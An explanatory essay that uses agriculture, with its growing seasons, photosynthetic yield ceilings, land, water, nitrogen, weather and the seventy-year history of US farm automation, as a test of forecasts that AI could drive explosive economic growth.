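# Agriculture as a test case for physical limits on AI-driven economic growth

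## Why is farming a useful test of forecasts of very fast growth from AI?

Some economists and AI researchers think that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Others expect the slow physical parts of the economy to limit growth, however capable the software becomes. Agriculture offers evidence on this disagreement because farmers have been replacing human and animal labour with machines for a century, yet wheat still takes months to ripen.

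### Explosive growth and the feedback behind it

The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years. In work for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as 30% a year. At that rate, output doubles in about 2.6 years and grows nearly fourteenfold in a decade. Comparing AI's effects to the Industrial Revolution leaves open the growth rate, which is what people disagree about. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that drives world output to grow by 20–30% a year.

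Davidson illustrates the pace with electricity. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes; at ten times the speed, they would have needed seven years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists advances of the past century, including synthetic fertilisers, high-yield crop strains, tractors, combine harvesters and genetically modified crops. If farming kept pace with the rest of the economy, explosive growth would bring changes of that size to farms in about ten years. Farming could grow more slowly, though, because Davidson defines explosive growth by total output, and faster growth in other sectors could make up the difference.

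The argument for expecting such fast growth begins with farming. According to Davidson, the world economy of ten thousand years ago took around 3,000 years to double. Occasional useful ideas, such as better ways to grow food, supported a larger population, which in turn had more ideas, so growth sped up over the millennia. This feedback ended around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children even as they got wealthier. New ideas then made people richer without increasing the population, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady rate. The early figures are very uncertain, and many economists instead attribute the acceleration to a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution, which would give less reason to expect a repeat.

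AI could restore the feedback loop between output and research. Systems that did research as well as people do would design better chips and software, and the income from their other inventions would pay for more computers, so the number of artificial researchers would grow along with output. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that a country can buy more machines and buildings as it gets richer, but it cannot quickly add workers. If AI did the work, every major input would grow with spending. Growth would then accelerate because doubling the inputs would more than double output. The extra workers and equipment would also produce new ideas, which everyone can use at once. Davidson gives the example of adding laptops to an economy. The first billion would raise output, but the eleventh billion would hardly do so because too few people would be left to use them. Software that could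 use a laptop as a worker does would remove that limit.

People who take this reasoning seriously still disagree about how much to trust it. Epoch AI gives about even odds of 30% annual growth this century, while Davidson gives at least 10%. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu both assumed AI that could do most or all human tasks, but their forecasts differed. Besiroglu, a research scientist, gave a 65% chance of growth at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, while Clancy, an economist, gave 10–20%.

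### Why cheap thinking may not be enough

One objection to forecasts of very fast growth is that more intelligence does not by itself speed up physical processes. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic and an optimist about AI, makes this point clearly in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He writes that "the world only moves so fast", noting that cells and animals run at a fixed speed and that many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. But he does not think such delays will leave very capable AI with little to add, and he expects intelligence to find ways around many of the obstacles in time.

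A bakery's total factor productivity (TFP) is the amount of bread it makes per unit of all its measured inputs combined, such as flour, labor, ovens and electricity. If the owner doubles every input and bakes twice as many loaves, TFP stays the same. If a better-run shift bakes a tenth more loaves from the same inputs, TFP rises by a tenth. For a whole economy, TFP growth is the part of output growth that extra inputs do not explain.

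If a bakery buys a mixer that kneads a hundred times faster, the dough still needs hours to rise, so the bakery sells a few more loaves, or the same number with less labour. Rising is a weak link, a step that limits total output because the other steps cannot replace it.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one thing can replace another. Economists estimate it from how buyers respond when relative prices change. Flour from one mill replaces flour from another almost perfectly, so a small price difference sends the baker to the cheaper mill, and the elasticity is very high. Kneading cannot replace rising, so the elasticity between them is close to zero. When the elasticity is below 1, every input is essential, and output stays finite even with an unlimited supply of one input. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use 0.3 for the tasks that make up production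 in the United States, so a 10% change in relative prices shifts the mix of tasks by only about 3%.

When the elasticity is below 1, buyers spend a smaller share of their money on an input as it becomes very cheap, a pattern anyone can check for in the accounts. Jones and Tonetti find it with computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American private-business income that goes to computing equipment and software fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) argues that nobody has become millions of times more productive as a result, because a person still has to decide what to compute.

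According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026), much of the disagreement between the two groups is about how much weight to put on weak links. Clancy imagines an assembly line on which machines take over half the tasks and finish them instantly. The line speeds up only as far as the displaced workers can help with the other half, so it runs only twice as fast. Besiroglu replies that as a bottleneck's price rises, investors pay to automate it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a recent growth model in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances quickly enough.

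Both sides of that exchange treat human labour as the scarce input. Workers can move to the slow task, and a machine may one day do it. But adding bakers does not make dough rise faster, and a robot baker would wait just as long. Farming has many steps like this, so it is a harder test of these forecasts than office or assembly-line work.

### Proofs and crops

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that how much AI speeds up research in a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Mathematics scores well on all three, because nearly all of a mathematician's work is reasoning and a computer can check the results.

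*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months in 2026. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 problems in one day. Each took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, and 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). On 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The website Left to Solve now lists 57,410 open problems, and anyone can set an AI agent to work on one. An answer counts only if it passes a proof checker.

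Plant breeders have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. To test a promising new wheat, somebody must sow the seed, wait for the harvest and weigh it, and the result holds for that field in that year. Breeders therefore run multi-environment trials, which test the same candidates at many sites over several years. More money can add sites, but it can't speed up the seasons. The results can also go out of date, because a variety that resists a disease today can lose its resistance when the disease evolves. In mathematics, by contrast, djbinder notes that "once a theorem is proven it stays proven".

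Better reasoning would still help breeders fill each season's plots with stronger candidates. Amodei expects larger gains across biology. Much of the field's progress has come from a few tools and techniques, such as gene editing, that small groups of clever people found, often years later than they could have. Amodei thinks that many more talented researchers could find such tools ten times as fast, and that many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so people could pursue them at the same time. On this view, AI's largest contribution to farming might be a new way of learning about plants that needs fewer seasons.

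Rapid progress in mathematics should not be mistaken for rapid economic growth either. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected that some of the ideas would find one once people had absorbed them. So far, AI's rapid discoveries in a field where results can be checked instantly have not raised the economy's physical output.

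### What recommends farming as a test, and what might mislead

Farming has long records, and its automation has largely already happened, so people can study the results. Jones and Tonetti can follow American agriculture from 1950 to 2021 in data from the US Department of Agriculture, while their series for cars, computers, retail and software run only from 1987 to 2017. Farmers have gone from tilling by hand to an ox and plough to tractors that steer by satellite, and a single combine harvester does work that once took dozens of people. The tasks themselves, tilling the soil and planting the seed, have hardly changed, so the record shows how better machines affect a stable set of tasks. Farm TFP in the department's data grew faster than TFP in private business as a whole. After all this progress, any farm work that is still slow is probably not slow for lack of effort to speed it up.

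Farming is also a useful test because it depends on land. Economists call land a fixed factor, an input whose supply does not grow with the economy, and as the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) notes, AI will not create more of it. Davidson cites one account of the Industrial Revolution in which growth rose once firms could adopt methods that used less land. Textile mills could reduce their dependence on land far more than wheat farms could.

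Epoch AI considers land a weak objection to explosive growth because cities could cover roughly a hundred times more of it. That argument works for factories and data centres but does little for food, because cities now occupy about a hundredth of the available land and would have to expand onto farmland to cover the rest.

Farming could be a poor guide, partly because it is a small part of GDP in rich countries and might stagnate while total GDP grew very fast. But that small share is partly a result of automation. Besiroglu notes that it plummeted after machines took over tasks such as ploughing and harvesting, and expects the sectors that AI is slowest to automate to become relatively more expensive and draw in investment. If food production were one of those sectors, its share could rise again. Whether slow growth in farming could hold back the rest of the economy depends on the elasticity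 of substitution between food and other goods, so it cannot be judged from farming's current share alone.

Demand for food is also limited. People in an economy fourteen times larger would not buy fourteen times as many potatoes, and a country's harvests may barely grow because its people already have enough to eat. The fair test is therefore how fast farmers could raise output, or cut the land and labour they use, if buyers wanted them to.

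Governments regulate seeds, pesticides and food heavily, so some of the historical delay comes from rules and is weak evidence about less regulated industries. The machines that transformed farming also replaced muscle, one task at a time. Besiroglu argues that this is why earlier automation never sped up growth: each technology took over a small slice of production and required costly changes around it, whereas AI that could do whatever a person does might take over many tasks together. If so, judging by the history of the tractor would lead us to underestimate how much AI will change the judgement and planning in farming, though that history remains a good guide to the parts that consist of waiting for crops and animals to grow.

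### Limits on speed, on level and on predictability

The term "physical limits" covers several obstacles, and abundant AI would affect each differently. Amodei's list of factors that limit what intelligence can achieve includes the speed of the outside world, human constraints such as law and habit, physical laws, missing data and intrinsic complexity. In farming, these factors limit speed, the level of output or predictability.

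A limit on speed is the minimum time a step takes. Biology sets some of these times, such as the weeks a grain needs to fill. Others come from law or business, such as a regulator's review or a farmer's habit of trying a new seed on one field before sowing the rest, and people can agree to shorten them. A long delay does not always mean slow growth. If breeders start a new variety every year and each takes ten years, farmers get one a year once the first arrives, though at 30% annual growth the economy would be nearly fourteen times larger by then. Delay lowers the rate of progress when each step has to wait for the last, as when breeders choose the parents of the next generation from the offspring of this one.

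A limit on level caps how much a process can produce, however long anyone works at it. Farming has such a limit because a hectare receives a certain amount of sunlight and a plant can turn only part of it into grain. The faster output grows, the sooner it reaches the limit. If farmers could at most double the world's harvest, growth of 30% a year would reach the limit in 2.6 years, while growth of 3% would take more than twenty. New technology may raise limits that come from today's crops, but not those set by physics.

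Limits on predictability slow farming because results that nobody can calculate have to be tested, and a test takes a season. Crop varieties rank differently in different places and years, which breeders call genotype-by-environment interaction, so the best variety in one county may do less well in the next. Where the problem is missing data, breeders can plant more plots and feed the measurements to better models. More data helps less with intrinsic complexity, such as that of the weather, on which every harvest depends. Weather is a chaotic system, and Amodei expects even a very powerful AI to predict such systems only marginally further ahead than present computers do.

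## Which parts of food production cannot be hurried?

### Crops and their seasons

A grain crop needs three to ten months between sowing and harvest, and after sowing, a farmer can buy very little that brings the harvest forward. Most rice varieties take 100 to 150 days, spring wheat takes 100 to 120, and soybeans take about as long. Winter wheat takes eight to ten months because farmers sow it in autumn and it needs weeks of cold before it will flower. Maize (corn) usually takes four to five months in the American Midwest. Seed companies rate maize hybrids by days to maturity, though the ratings only roughly match calendar days. The hybrid that won the National Corn Growers Association's 2025 yield contest was rated at 118 days, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *2025 NCGA Corn Yield Contest Results* (2025).

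Farmers can shorten a crop's growing time by choosing fast-maturing varieties or warmer places, where plants develop faster, but they usually harvest less grain. A crop builds its harvest from the sunlight that its leaves catch, and one that ripens three weeks sooner has caught three weeks less of it. Rizzo, Monzon and colleagues (2022), in *Climate and agronomy, not genetics, underpin recent maize yield gains*, found that yields rose when the grain had longer to fill. They combined records from about 3,000 irrigated maize fields a year in Nebraska, from 2005 to 2018, with a computer model of the crop. Weather alone had raised yield potential (the yield of an adapted variety when water, nutrients, pests and disease do not limit it) by 89 kilograms per hectare each year. Daily sunshine had not increased, but cooler weather had given the grain more time to fill. This weather trend explained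 nearly half of the gain in farmers' yields.

Growing several crops a year avoids much of this loss, because the second crop uses light that would otherwise fall on bare soil. The number of crops that will fit depends on the climate. The Canadian prairies and the northern Corn Belt have one season between frosts. On the North China Plain, farmers harvest winter wheat in June and sow maize straight after, and in Vietnam's Mekong Delta many take three rice crops a year from the same field. Irrigation can add a dry-season crop where winters are warm. Fast-maturing varieties also help. NCGA (2026) opened a pilot contest class for hybrids rated at 99 days or less, and *family secrets*, an article in John Deere's magazine, describes a member of a contest-winning Virginia family looking at two short maize crops in one season. Rizzo and colleagues think that in favourable regions extra harvests are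 a more likely source of growth than larger ones.

Growing time limits total output less than it appears to, because crops in different fields grow at the same time. A country that sowed twice the area could harvest about twice as much within a year. Breeders have to work in sequence, since they need the results of one harvest to plan the next. Speed breeding removes some of the wait by using long artificial days to grow several generations of small plants a year, but it produces seed for selection, not grain in bulk.

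### Trees and herds

Tree crops take years to start producing. Oil palms and coffee bushes first bear about three years after planting and cocoa trees after three to five, and all need several more years to reach full production. Growers have shortened the wait for some crops. A full-sized apple tree may take six years or more to fruit, but the same variety on a dwarfing rootstock fruits in two or three. Grafting also helps because a cutting from a mature tree skips a seedling's juvenile years. Growers with more money can plant more trees at once, but they still have to wait years for the first fruit.

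The time it takes to produce meat varies widely between farm animals. A chick hatches after 21 days and reaches slaughter weight in six or seven weeks. A sow carries her litter for 114 days, and the piglets are ready for market at about six months. A cow is pregnant for a little over nine months and the calf typically grows for another year and a half, so producing beef takes more than two years from conception. Breeding and better feed can shorten these times a great deal. American chickens of the 1920s needed about 112 days to reach 2.5 pounds, while today's birds pass six pounds in about 47 days, though the changes that made this possible have also contributed to lameness and heart trouble.

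Cattle are the clearest case of a biological limit on the growth rate itself, because a cow has about one calf a year. If ranchers kept every heifer for breeding, half of all calves were female and no animal died, the number of cows would grow by about 37% a year, since heifers first calve at about two years old. With more ordinary losses (one cow in ten leaving the herd each year, and 85 calves surviving for every hundred cows), growth would fall to about 24%, below the 30% that defines explosive growth. Beef supply would also dip at first, since ranchers would have no heifers to sell. Dairy farmers already buy sorted semen that gives about nine female calves in ten, and if all ranchers used it, the herd could grow by over 40% a year.

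Poultry farmers can expand their flocks quickly, since one hen can produce more than a hundred chicks a year. But chickens and most pigs eat grain, so the supply of meat still depends on how much plants can grow.

### How much grain sunlight can make

Zhu, Long and Ort (2010), in *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield*, calculate the yield of a healthy, well-fed crop by multiplying the sunlight that falls during the season by three fractions: the fraction of the light that the leaves intercept, the fraction of that energy that the plant stores as its own matter, and the fraction of that matter that ends up as grain. Dividing the result by the energy in a kilogram of grain gives the harvest in kilograms.

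Plants lose most of the energy in sunlight when they convert it into stored chemical energy. Of every 100 units of solar energy, about 51 arrive at wavelengths that photosynthesis can barely use, and another 5 bounce off the leaf or pass through it. A blue photon carries more energy than a red one but drives no more photosynthesis, and the excess, almost 7 units, is lost as heat. About 25 more are lost to thermodynamic limits and the chemistry of turning carbon dioxide into sugar. That leaves 12.6 units in C3 plants, the group that includes wheat, rice and soybeans.

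C3 plants then lose about half of the remaining energy to photorespiration. Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide, sometimes binds oxygen instead, and the plant uses energy to undo the error. The plant also burns at least 30% of its sugar to grow and maintain its cells. At 30 °C and the carbon dioxide level of 2009, a C3 plant can therefore, in theory, convert at most 4.6% of the energy in the sunlight its leaves intercept into biomass.

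Maize, sorghum and sugar cane belong to the other main group, C4. Their leaves concentrate carbon dioxide around Rubisco, which nearly eliminates photorespiration. Concentrating it takes energy, so C4 plants need at least 12 photons for each molecule of carbon dioxide, against 8 in a C3 plant before photorespiration. C4 plants still have a higher maximum efficiency, at 6%. Their advantage shrinks as carbon dioxide accumulates in the air and photorespiration weakens in C3 plants. It disappears near 700 parts per million, according to *What is the maximum efficiency with which photosynthesis can convert solar energy* (2008); the air now holds about 430.

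For maize, take 2,800 megajoules of sunlight per square metre over a season. Suppose that the leaves intercept 90% of it, the plant converts 6% of that, half of the plant is grain, and a kilogram of grain holds 17 megajoules:

2,800 × 0.90 × 0.06 × 0.5 ÷ 17 ≈ 4.4 kilograms per square metre, or about 44 tonnes per hectare.

The inputs are fairly sound. A sunny Corn Belt summer delivers about 21.5 megajoules a day, or 2,800 over 130 days. The 6% already allows for light that leaves reflect, so the 90% must account for light that misses the leaves, mostly in the weeks before they cover the ground. Half is a normal grain share for modern maize. Zhu and colleagues use 18 megajoules per kilogram for grain, which would lower the answer to 42 tonnes. The answer is in dry grain, but farmers report maize at 15.5% moisture, so 44 tonnes dry is about 53 tonnes as sold. The 6% is the most optimistic input,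 because it is a theoretical maximum that no crop has sustained through a season.

Three sources give farmers' corn yields to compare with the ceiling. *2023 NCGA Corn Yield Contest Results* (Smith, 2023) reports the world record, which David Hula set in Virginia. *Crop Production 2025 Summary* (USDA NASS, 2026), from the US Department of Agriculture's statistics service, gives the average for 2025, the highest ever. *USDA Lowers Corn Yield to 179.6 BPA* (DTN Progressive Farmer, 2026) gives the department's November estimate for 2026.

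| Maize yield | Bushels per acre | Tonnes per hectare, as sold | Tonnes per hectare, dry | Share of the 44-tonne ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World record, 2023 | 623.8 | 39.2 | 33.1 | 74% |
| Contest winner, 2025 | 572.3 | 35.9 | 30.4 | 68% |
| Yield potential, irrigated Nebraska, 2005–2018 | 250 | 15.7 | 13.3 | 30% |
| US average, 2025 | 186.5 | 11.7 | 9.9 | 22% |
| US average, 2026 (November estimate) | 179.6 | 11.3 | 9.5 | 21% |

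The record looks suspiciously close to the ceiling. If Hula's crop received 2,800 megajoules and put half of its growth into grain, it must have converted about 4.5% of the light. The highest season-long efficiencies Zhu and colleagues list are about 3.8%, in two vigorous C4 grasses. More likely, Hula's crop had more sunlight than the example assumes or put a larger share of its growth into grain, so its own ceiling was above 44 tonnes. Hula thinks 900 bushels per acre is possible, according to AgWeb's *David Hula Hit Another New Record Corn Yield With 623 BPA*. That would be about 48 tonnes dry, which would need a better season than the example's even at the full 6%.

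Estimates of the maximum yield have long depended on such assumptions. According to The Maize Page, an online reference, the crop scientist Matthijs Tollenaar simulated maize growth in 1985 and put the maximum between 32 and 83 tonnes per hectare. The lower figure assumed the plant's existing physiology under ideal conditions, and the higher one allowed for longer grain filling, more leaf area and more efficient photosynthesis. The record was 23.5 tonnes at the time and has since passed 32.

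Ordinary fields are far below all these numbers. According to *Improving crop yield potential*, C3 crops convert about 2% of sunlight and C4 crops about 3%, even under good conditions. One reason is that leaves at the top of the crop receive more light than they can use, while the leaves below are shaded. In full sun, a leaf uses less than a tenth of the photons it absorbs.

Experiments confirm that light and photosynthesis limit the yields of well-tended crops. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Solar Radiation Effects on Dry Matter Accumulations and Transfer in Maize*, shaded irrigated, heavily fertilised maize in Xinjiang, western China, with nylon nets from flowering to maturity. Blocking 15% of the light cut yields by 7–12%, depending on the hybrid, and blocking half cut them by about 60%. In Illinois, researchers released carbon dioxide over open soybean plots, raising its concentration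 from 380 to 550 parts per million, and yields rose by 15%.

Knowledge could raise yields by helping crops keep their leaves for more of the year. Miscanthus, a cold-tolerant relative of maize, produced 60% more plant matter than maize in the Midwest while using light with almost the same efficiency, because its leaves covered the ground four weeks earlier and lasted four weeks longer. Breeders have little left to gain from increasing the share of light that leaves catch or the share of the plant that becomes grain. Modern crops already catch most of the light once their leaves cover the ground, and *Maximizing the Radiation Use Efficiency* notes that the grain share of maize has been stable for decades in most major growing areas.

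The other way is to improve photosynthesis itself. Zhu and colleagues suggest more upright leaves that let light reach the lower ones, a chemical bypass for photorespiration and better versions of Rubisco, and estimate that such changes together could more than double yield potential. *Coordination of carbon assimilation, allocation, and utilization for systemic improvement* lists the bypass among near-term projects and the conversion of C3 crops to C4 among long-term ones. The 4.6% and 6% ceilings apply to plants as they have evolved, so they are not strict physical limits. Biologists are also working on carbon-fixing pathways that do not exist in nature, according to *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications*. Even with such changes, plants could use only about half of the solar spectrum and would remain subject to the thermodynamic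 limit.

Raising American maize yields from their 2025 average to 44 tonnes per hectare would multiply them by about 4.5. That would take less than six years at 30% annual growth and about fifty years at 3%.

### Land, water and nitrogen

A limit on yield per hectare matters less if farmers can plant more land. They grow crops on about 1.6 billion hectares, and in 2012 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that another 1.4 billion hectares of good land lay outside forests, towns and protected areas. Much of this land is in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America. Herders already graze a good part of it, and a lot of the rest lacks roads or water. With enough money, some of it could be brought into use within a few years, but this would destroy a lot of grassland and release a lot of stored carbon. Using all of it would not quite double the cropped area, so new land alone could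 not sustain explosive growth for even three years.

In the blog post *Upgrading photosynthesis*, Knowles argues that the bottleneck is land, water and technology, not sunlight. This is compatible with the ceiling above, which applies to one hectare rather than the whole planet. Knowles also points out that most of the land people use goes to feed or fodder for livestock, so the food system turns only about 0.0125% of the light it receives into calories. If people ate less meat, the same land could feed more people without any change in the plants.

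On much of the world's cropland, water limits yields well before light does. For the western Corn Belt, Grassini (2009) calculated that maize yields no grain from the first 100 millimetres of seasonal water and about 19 kilograms per hectare from each further millimetre, or about one kilogram of grain per half cubic metre of water.

Dry conditions reduce American wheat yields. The average winter wheat yield in 2025 was 54.9 bushels per acre, or 3.7 tonnes per hectare, with lower yields in the dry western plains (farmdoc daily, 2026). This was the second-highest average on record, after 2016. Dunlap (2025), in *National Wheat Foundation Awards Highest Harvest Yields*, reports that the best entry in that year's national contest, on irrigated land in Idaho, yielded 228 bushels per acre, more than four times the average. Both yields are well below the 34 tonnes per hectare calculated from sunlight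 at a C3 plant's 4.6% efficiency. In maize, Reyes, Messina and colleagues (2015), in *Soil water capture trends over 50 years of single-cross maize*, found that hybrids from five decades of breeding drew about the same amount of water from the soil, so the newer ones must yield more because they use it better.

Energy can relax the water limit. Yang and colleagues gave their maize about 540 millimetres of irrigation, or 5,400 cubic metres per hectare. Pumping that much from a well 50 metres deep takes roughly 1,200 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Desalinating seawater takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so producing the same amount would take about 19,000 kilowatt-hours, nearly as much as two American homes use in a year. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour and Grassini's figure for grain gained per unit of water, desalination alone would add about $4.60 to the cost of a bushel of maize,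 which sold for about $4 in 2024 and 2025. Farmers therefore cannot afford to grow staple grain with desalinated water today, but they could if electricity became several times cheaper, at least near the coast. Groundwater is cheaper, but where farmers pump it faster than rain refills it, as in parts of the American High Plains, they use up water that later crops will need.

Nitrogen is the easiest of the three to buy. Factories make ammonia from air and, usually, natural gas, using roughly 35 gigajoules per tonne. The Nebraska farmers whom Rizzo and colleagues surveyed applied 220 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare in 2018. Making that much takes about 9 gigajoules, or 5% of the energy in a typical harvest there. The farmers had applied 187 kilograms in 2005, and the increase added more to their yields than any other change in practice.

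Each extra kilogram of nitrogen adds less grain, however. The farmer who set the 1985 record in Illinois applied about 610 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, according to the fertiliser list on The Maize Page, which is nearly three times the recent Nebraska rate for less than twice the yield. *Simultaneous gains in grain yield and nitrogen efficiency* (Mueller, Messina and Vyn, 2019) compared seven hybrids sold between 1946 and 2015 and found that the modern ones made more grain from each unit of nitrogen they took up. But grain itself contains nitrogen, and a maize crop of 44 tonnes per hectare would remove about 530 kilograms of it. Farmers can afford the energy for that much fertiliser. Pollution is the harder problem, because surplus nitrate washes into rivers and soil microbes turn some of it into nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas.

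### Weather and warming

American maize yields rose from 127.1 bushels per acre in 1996 to 186.5 in 2025, or about two bushels a year (USDA NASS, 2026). Yields fell in 11 of those 29 years. The largest drop came in the 2012 drought, when yields fell from 146.8 to 123.1 bushels, a loss equal to almost twelve years of average gains. The next year they reached 158.1 bushels. The November estimate for 2026 is nearly 4% below the 2025 record.

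Swings of this size make it impossible to guarantee next year's harvest, and they make a real improvement of two bushels hard to see when weather moves the average by ten or twenty. Irrigation removes much of the problem. On the irrigated Nebraska fields, average yield varied by about 12% from year to year and yield potential by only 5%, since sunshine and temperature change less than rain does. Grain stores and trade spread the remaining risk, because a drought rarely strikes every exporting region at once. Better forecasts, now including those from AI models, help farmers choose the day to sow or spray, but they do not change the weather for the rest of the season.

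Climate change is also shifting the average. *Effects of plant density on the aboveground dry matter and radiation-use efficiency* cites an estimate that each degree of global warming cuts maize yields by 7.4% on average, partly because heat shortens grain filling, the opposite of what happened in Nebraska. In 2021, Ariel Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues estimated that human-caused climate change since 1961 had left the world's agricultural TFP about 21% lower than it would otherwise have been, equivalent to losing the last seven years of growth. The losses were larger in warm regions such as Africa and Latin America.

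That figure comes from a statistical model of how farm productivity responds to weather, so its accuracy depends on how well past responses describe a warmer world. The loss also varies widely by place, as the Nebraska gains show. Even so, some of the technical progress of the past sixty years went into offsetting climate losses, and Rizzo and colleagues warn against projecting recent yield trends forward without removing the effect of the weather.

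### What could move each limit

| Limit | What it restricts | What could relax it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days from sowing to harvest | Speed | Quicker varieties and warmer sites, usually at a cost in yield | Weeks of sunlight to fill the grain |
| Harvests per year | Speed and level | Irrigation, quick varieties, two or three crops in succession | Frost and weak winter light |
| Years to first fruit | Speed | Grafting and dwarfing rootstocks | Two or more years of growth for most tree crops |
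| Cattle reproduction | Speed | Sorted semen, fewer losses | About one calf per cow each year |
| Pig and chicken growth | Speed, only slightly | Breeding, better feed, more barns | The supply of feed |
| Photosynthesis | Level | New knowledge: longer-lived leaves, better Rubisco, a bypass for photorespiration | Thermodynamics and the unusable half of sunlight |
| Land | Level | Money for roads and clearing; less livestock feed | A fixed area, much of it forest or pasture |
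| Water | Level and predictability | Energy for pumping and desalination | Water that crops lose through their leaves |
| Nitrogen | Level | Energy, in modest amounts; more efficient varieties | Pollution, and the nitrogen in the grain itself |
| Weather | Predictability | Irrigation, grain stores, trade, forecasts | Chaotic weather beyond the range of forecasts |
| Climate change | Level and predictability | Lower emissions, heat-tolerant varieties, moving crops | Warming that has already happened |

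## What did seventy years of automation do to farm output?

American farms produced about three times as much in 2023 as in 1948, with 76% less labour and 28% less land. They roughly doubled their use of bought-in materials such as seed, feed, fertiliser and fuel. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States*, output grew by 1.52% a year and total inputs by only 0.12%.

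Farm employment fell most among self-employed and family workers, from 7.60 million in 1950 to 2.06 million in 2000, while the number of hired workers fell from 2.33 million to 1.13 million (USDA ERS, *Farm Labor*). *The gap in hours worked between hired workers and self-employed and unpaid* (Wang, Hoppe and Hertz, 2022) reports that hours of farm work fell by more than 80% between 1948 and 2017. Since output almost tripled over those years, output per hour rose about fifteenfold, or nearly 4% a year. Total output grew at less than half that rate and took over forty years to double.

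### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti try to estimate how much of this came from machines taking over work. In their model, farm tasks are weak links, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. A farmer uses either a worker or a machine for each task, whichever costs less, so tasks pass from workers to machines as machines improve.

The switch itself adds nothing to productivity. A farmer who replaces a hired hand at the moment when the machine becomes slightly cheaper has saved almost nothing that day. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine's successors keep getting better and the hired hand's mostly do not. That gives a simple sum:

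TFP growth = shared growth + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − workers' improvement)

Shared growth is whatever raises productivity on every task: workers getting better, plus a remainder that Jones and Tonetti call "other" productivity.

Jones and Tonetti's calculation requires knowing how fast tasks moved to machines, which no statistical office records. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list about 150 tasks that a sector cannot do without and that people could in principle do by hand. The tool then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the answers. They call this their "heroic measurement". By these estimates, machines did less than half of the tasks in farming in 1950 and took over about 2% of the remaining ones each year. At that rate, by 2021 machines had taken over about three-quarters of the tasks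 that people did in 1950.

Output per worker, adjusted for labour's changing share of income, grew by 4.4% a year. With an elasticity of 0.3, about 2.9 points of that growth (2.0 ÷ 0.7) arose because automation left the remaining workers with fewer tasks to cover. That leaves at most 1.5% a year of shared growth. Farm TFP grew by 3.3% a year, and capital's share of farm income averaged 57%, so machines must have improved at least 3.2 points a year faster than workers. Both bounds assume that farmers automate the tasks with high labour costs first.

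Suppose automation stops in 1950. Tractors and combines keep improving, but only at the tasks machines already did, and people do everything else for the next 71 years. The mechanised tasks become very cheap and, as happened with computers, their share of income shrinks, so each further improvement in machines matters less.

| | Farming, 1950–2021 | Private business, 1950–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth per year | 3.3% | 1.2% |
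| Remaining labour tasks automated per year | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Machines' lead over workers, points per year | at least 3.2 | at least 3.6 |
| Capital's share of income, final year | 65.5% | 42.0% |
| The same, had automation stopped in 1950 | at most 12.7% | about zero |
| TFP growth lost, points per year | at least 0.9 | at least 1.0 |
| TFP growth lost, as a share | at least 28% | at least 87% |

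Jones and Tonetti give two reasons why farming loses a smaller share of its growth. Capital earns a much larger share of farm income than of business income, so that share has further to fall before it reaches zero, and machines' lead over workers was smaller in farming. Both are true, but they explain little of the gap between 28% and 87%, because the losses are almost equal in percentage points. The shares differ mainly because farming had much more growth, and most of the extra growth came from something other than newly automated tasks.

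The 28% depends on the assumptions. It falls to 22% with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 39% with 0.5. In the January 2026 slides *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 as their baseline, and halving ChatGPT's automation rate then cut the farm figure from 39% to 19%. The same baseline gave 134% for private business, which would mean that productivity outside farming would have fallen without new automation. Because the figures changed this much within three months, they are best treated as rough estimates, but the contrast between farming and the rest of business appears in every version.

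### The growth that newly automated tasks do not explain

Of the 3.3%, about 0.9 points came from machines on tasks automated after 1950, about 0.9 from better machines on tasks automated before then, and up to 1.5 from shared growth. In private business, shared growth is slightly negative.

The model cannot separate the 1.5 points into their sources, but the history of farming suggests some possible ones. In *Innovation, Growth and Structural Change in American Agriculture*, Alston and Pardey describe waves of mechanical, biological and chemical innovation, of which only the mechanical replaces workers. Maize yields rose from about 38 bushels per acre in 1950 to 186.5 in 2025. Bigger tractors account for little of that increase, and better seed and more nitrogen account for much more. ERS also cites better livestock genetics and changes in how farmers organise their businesses, including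 the move to larger farms.

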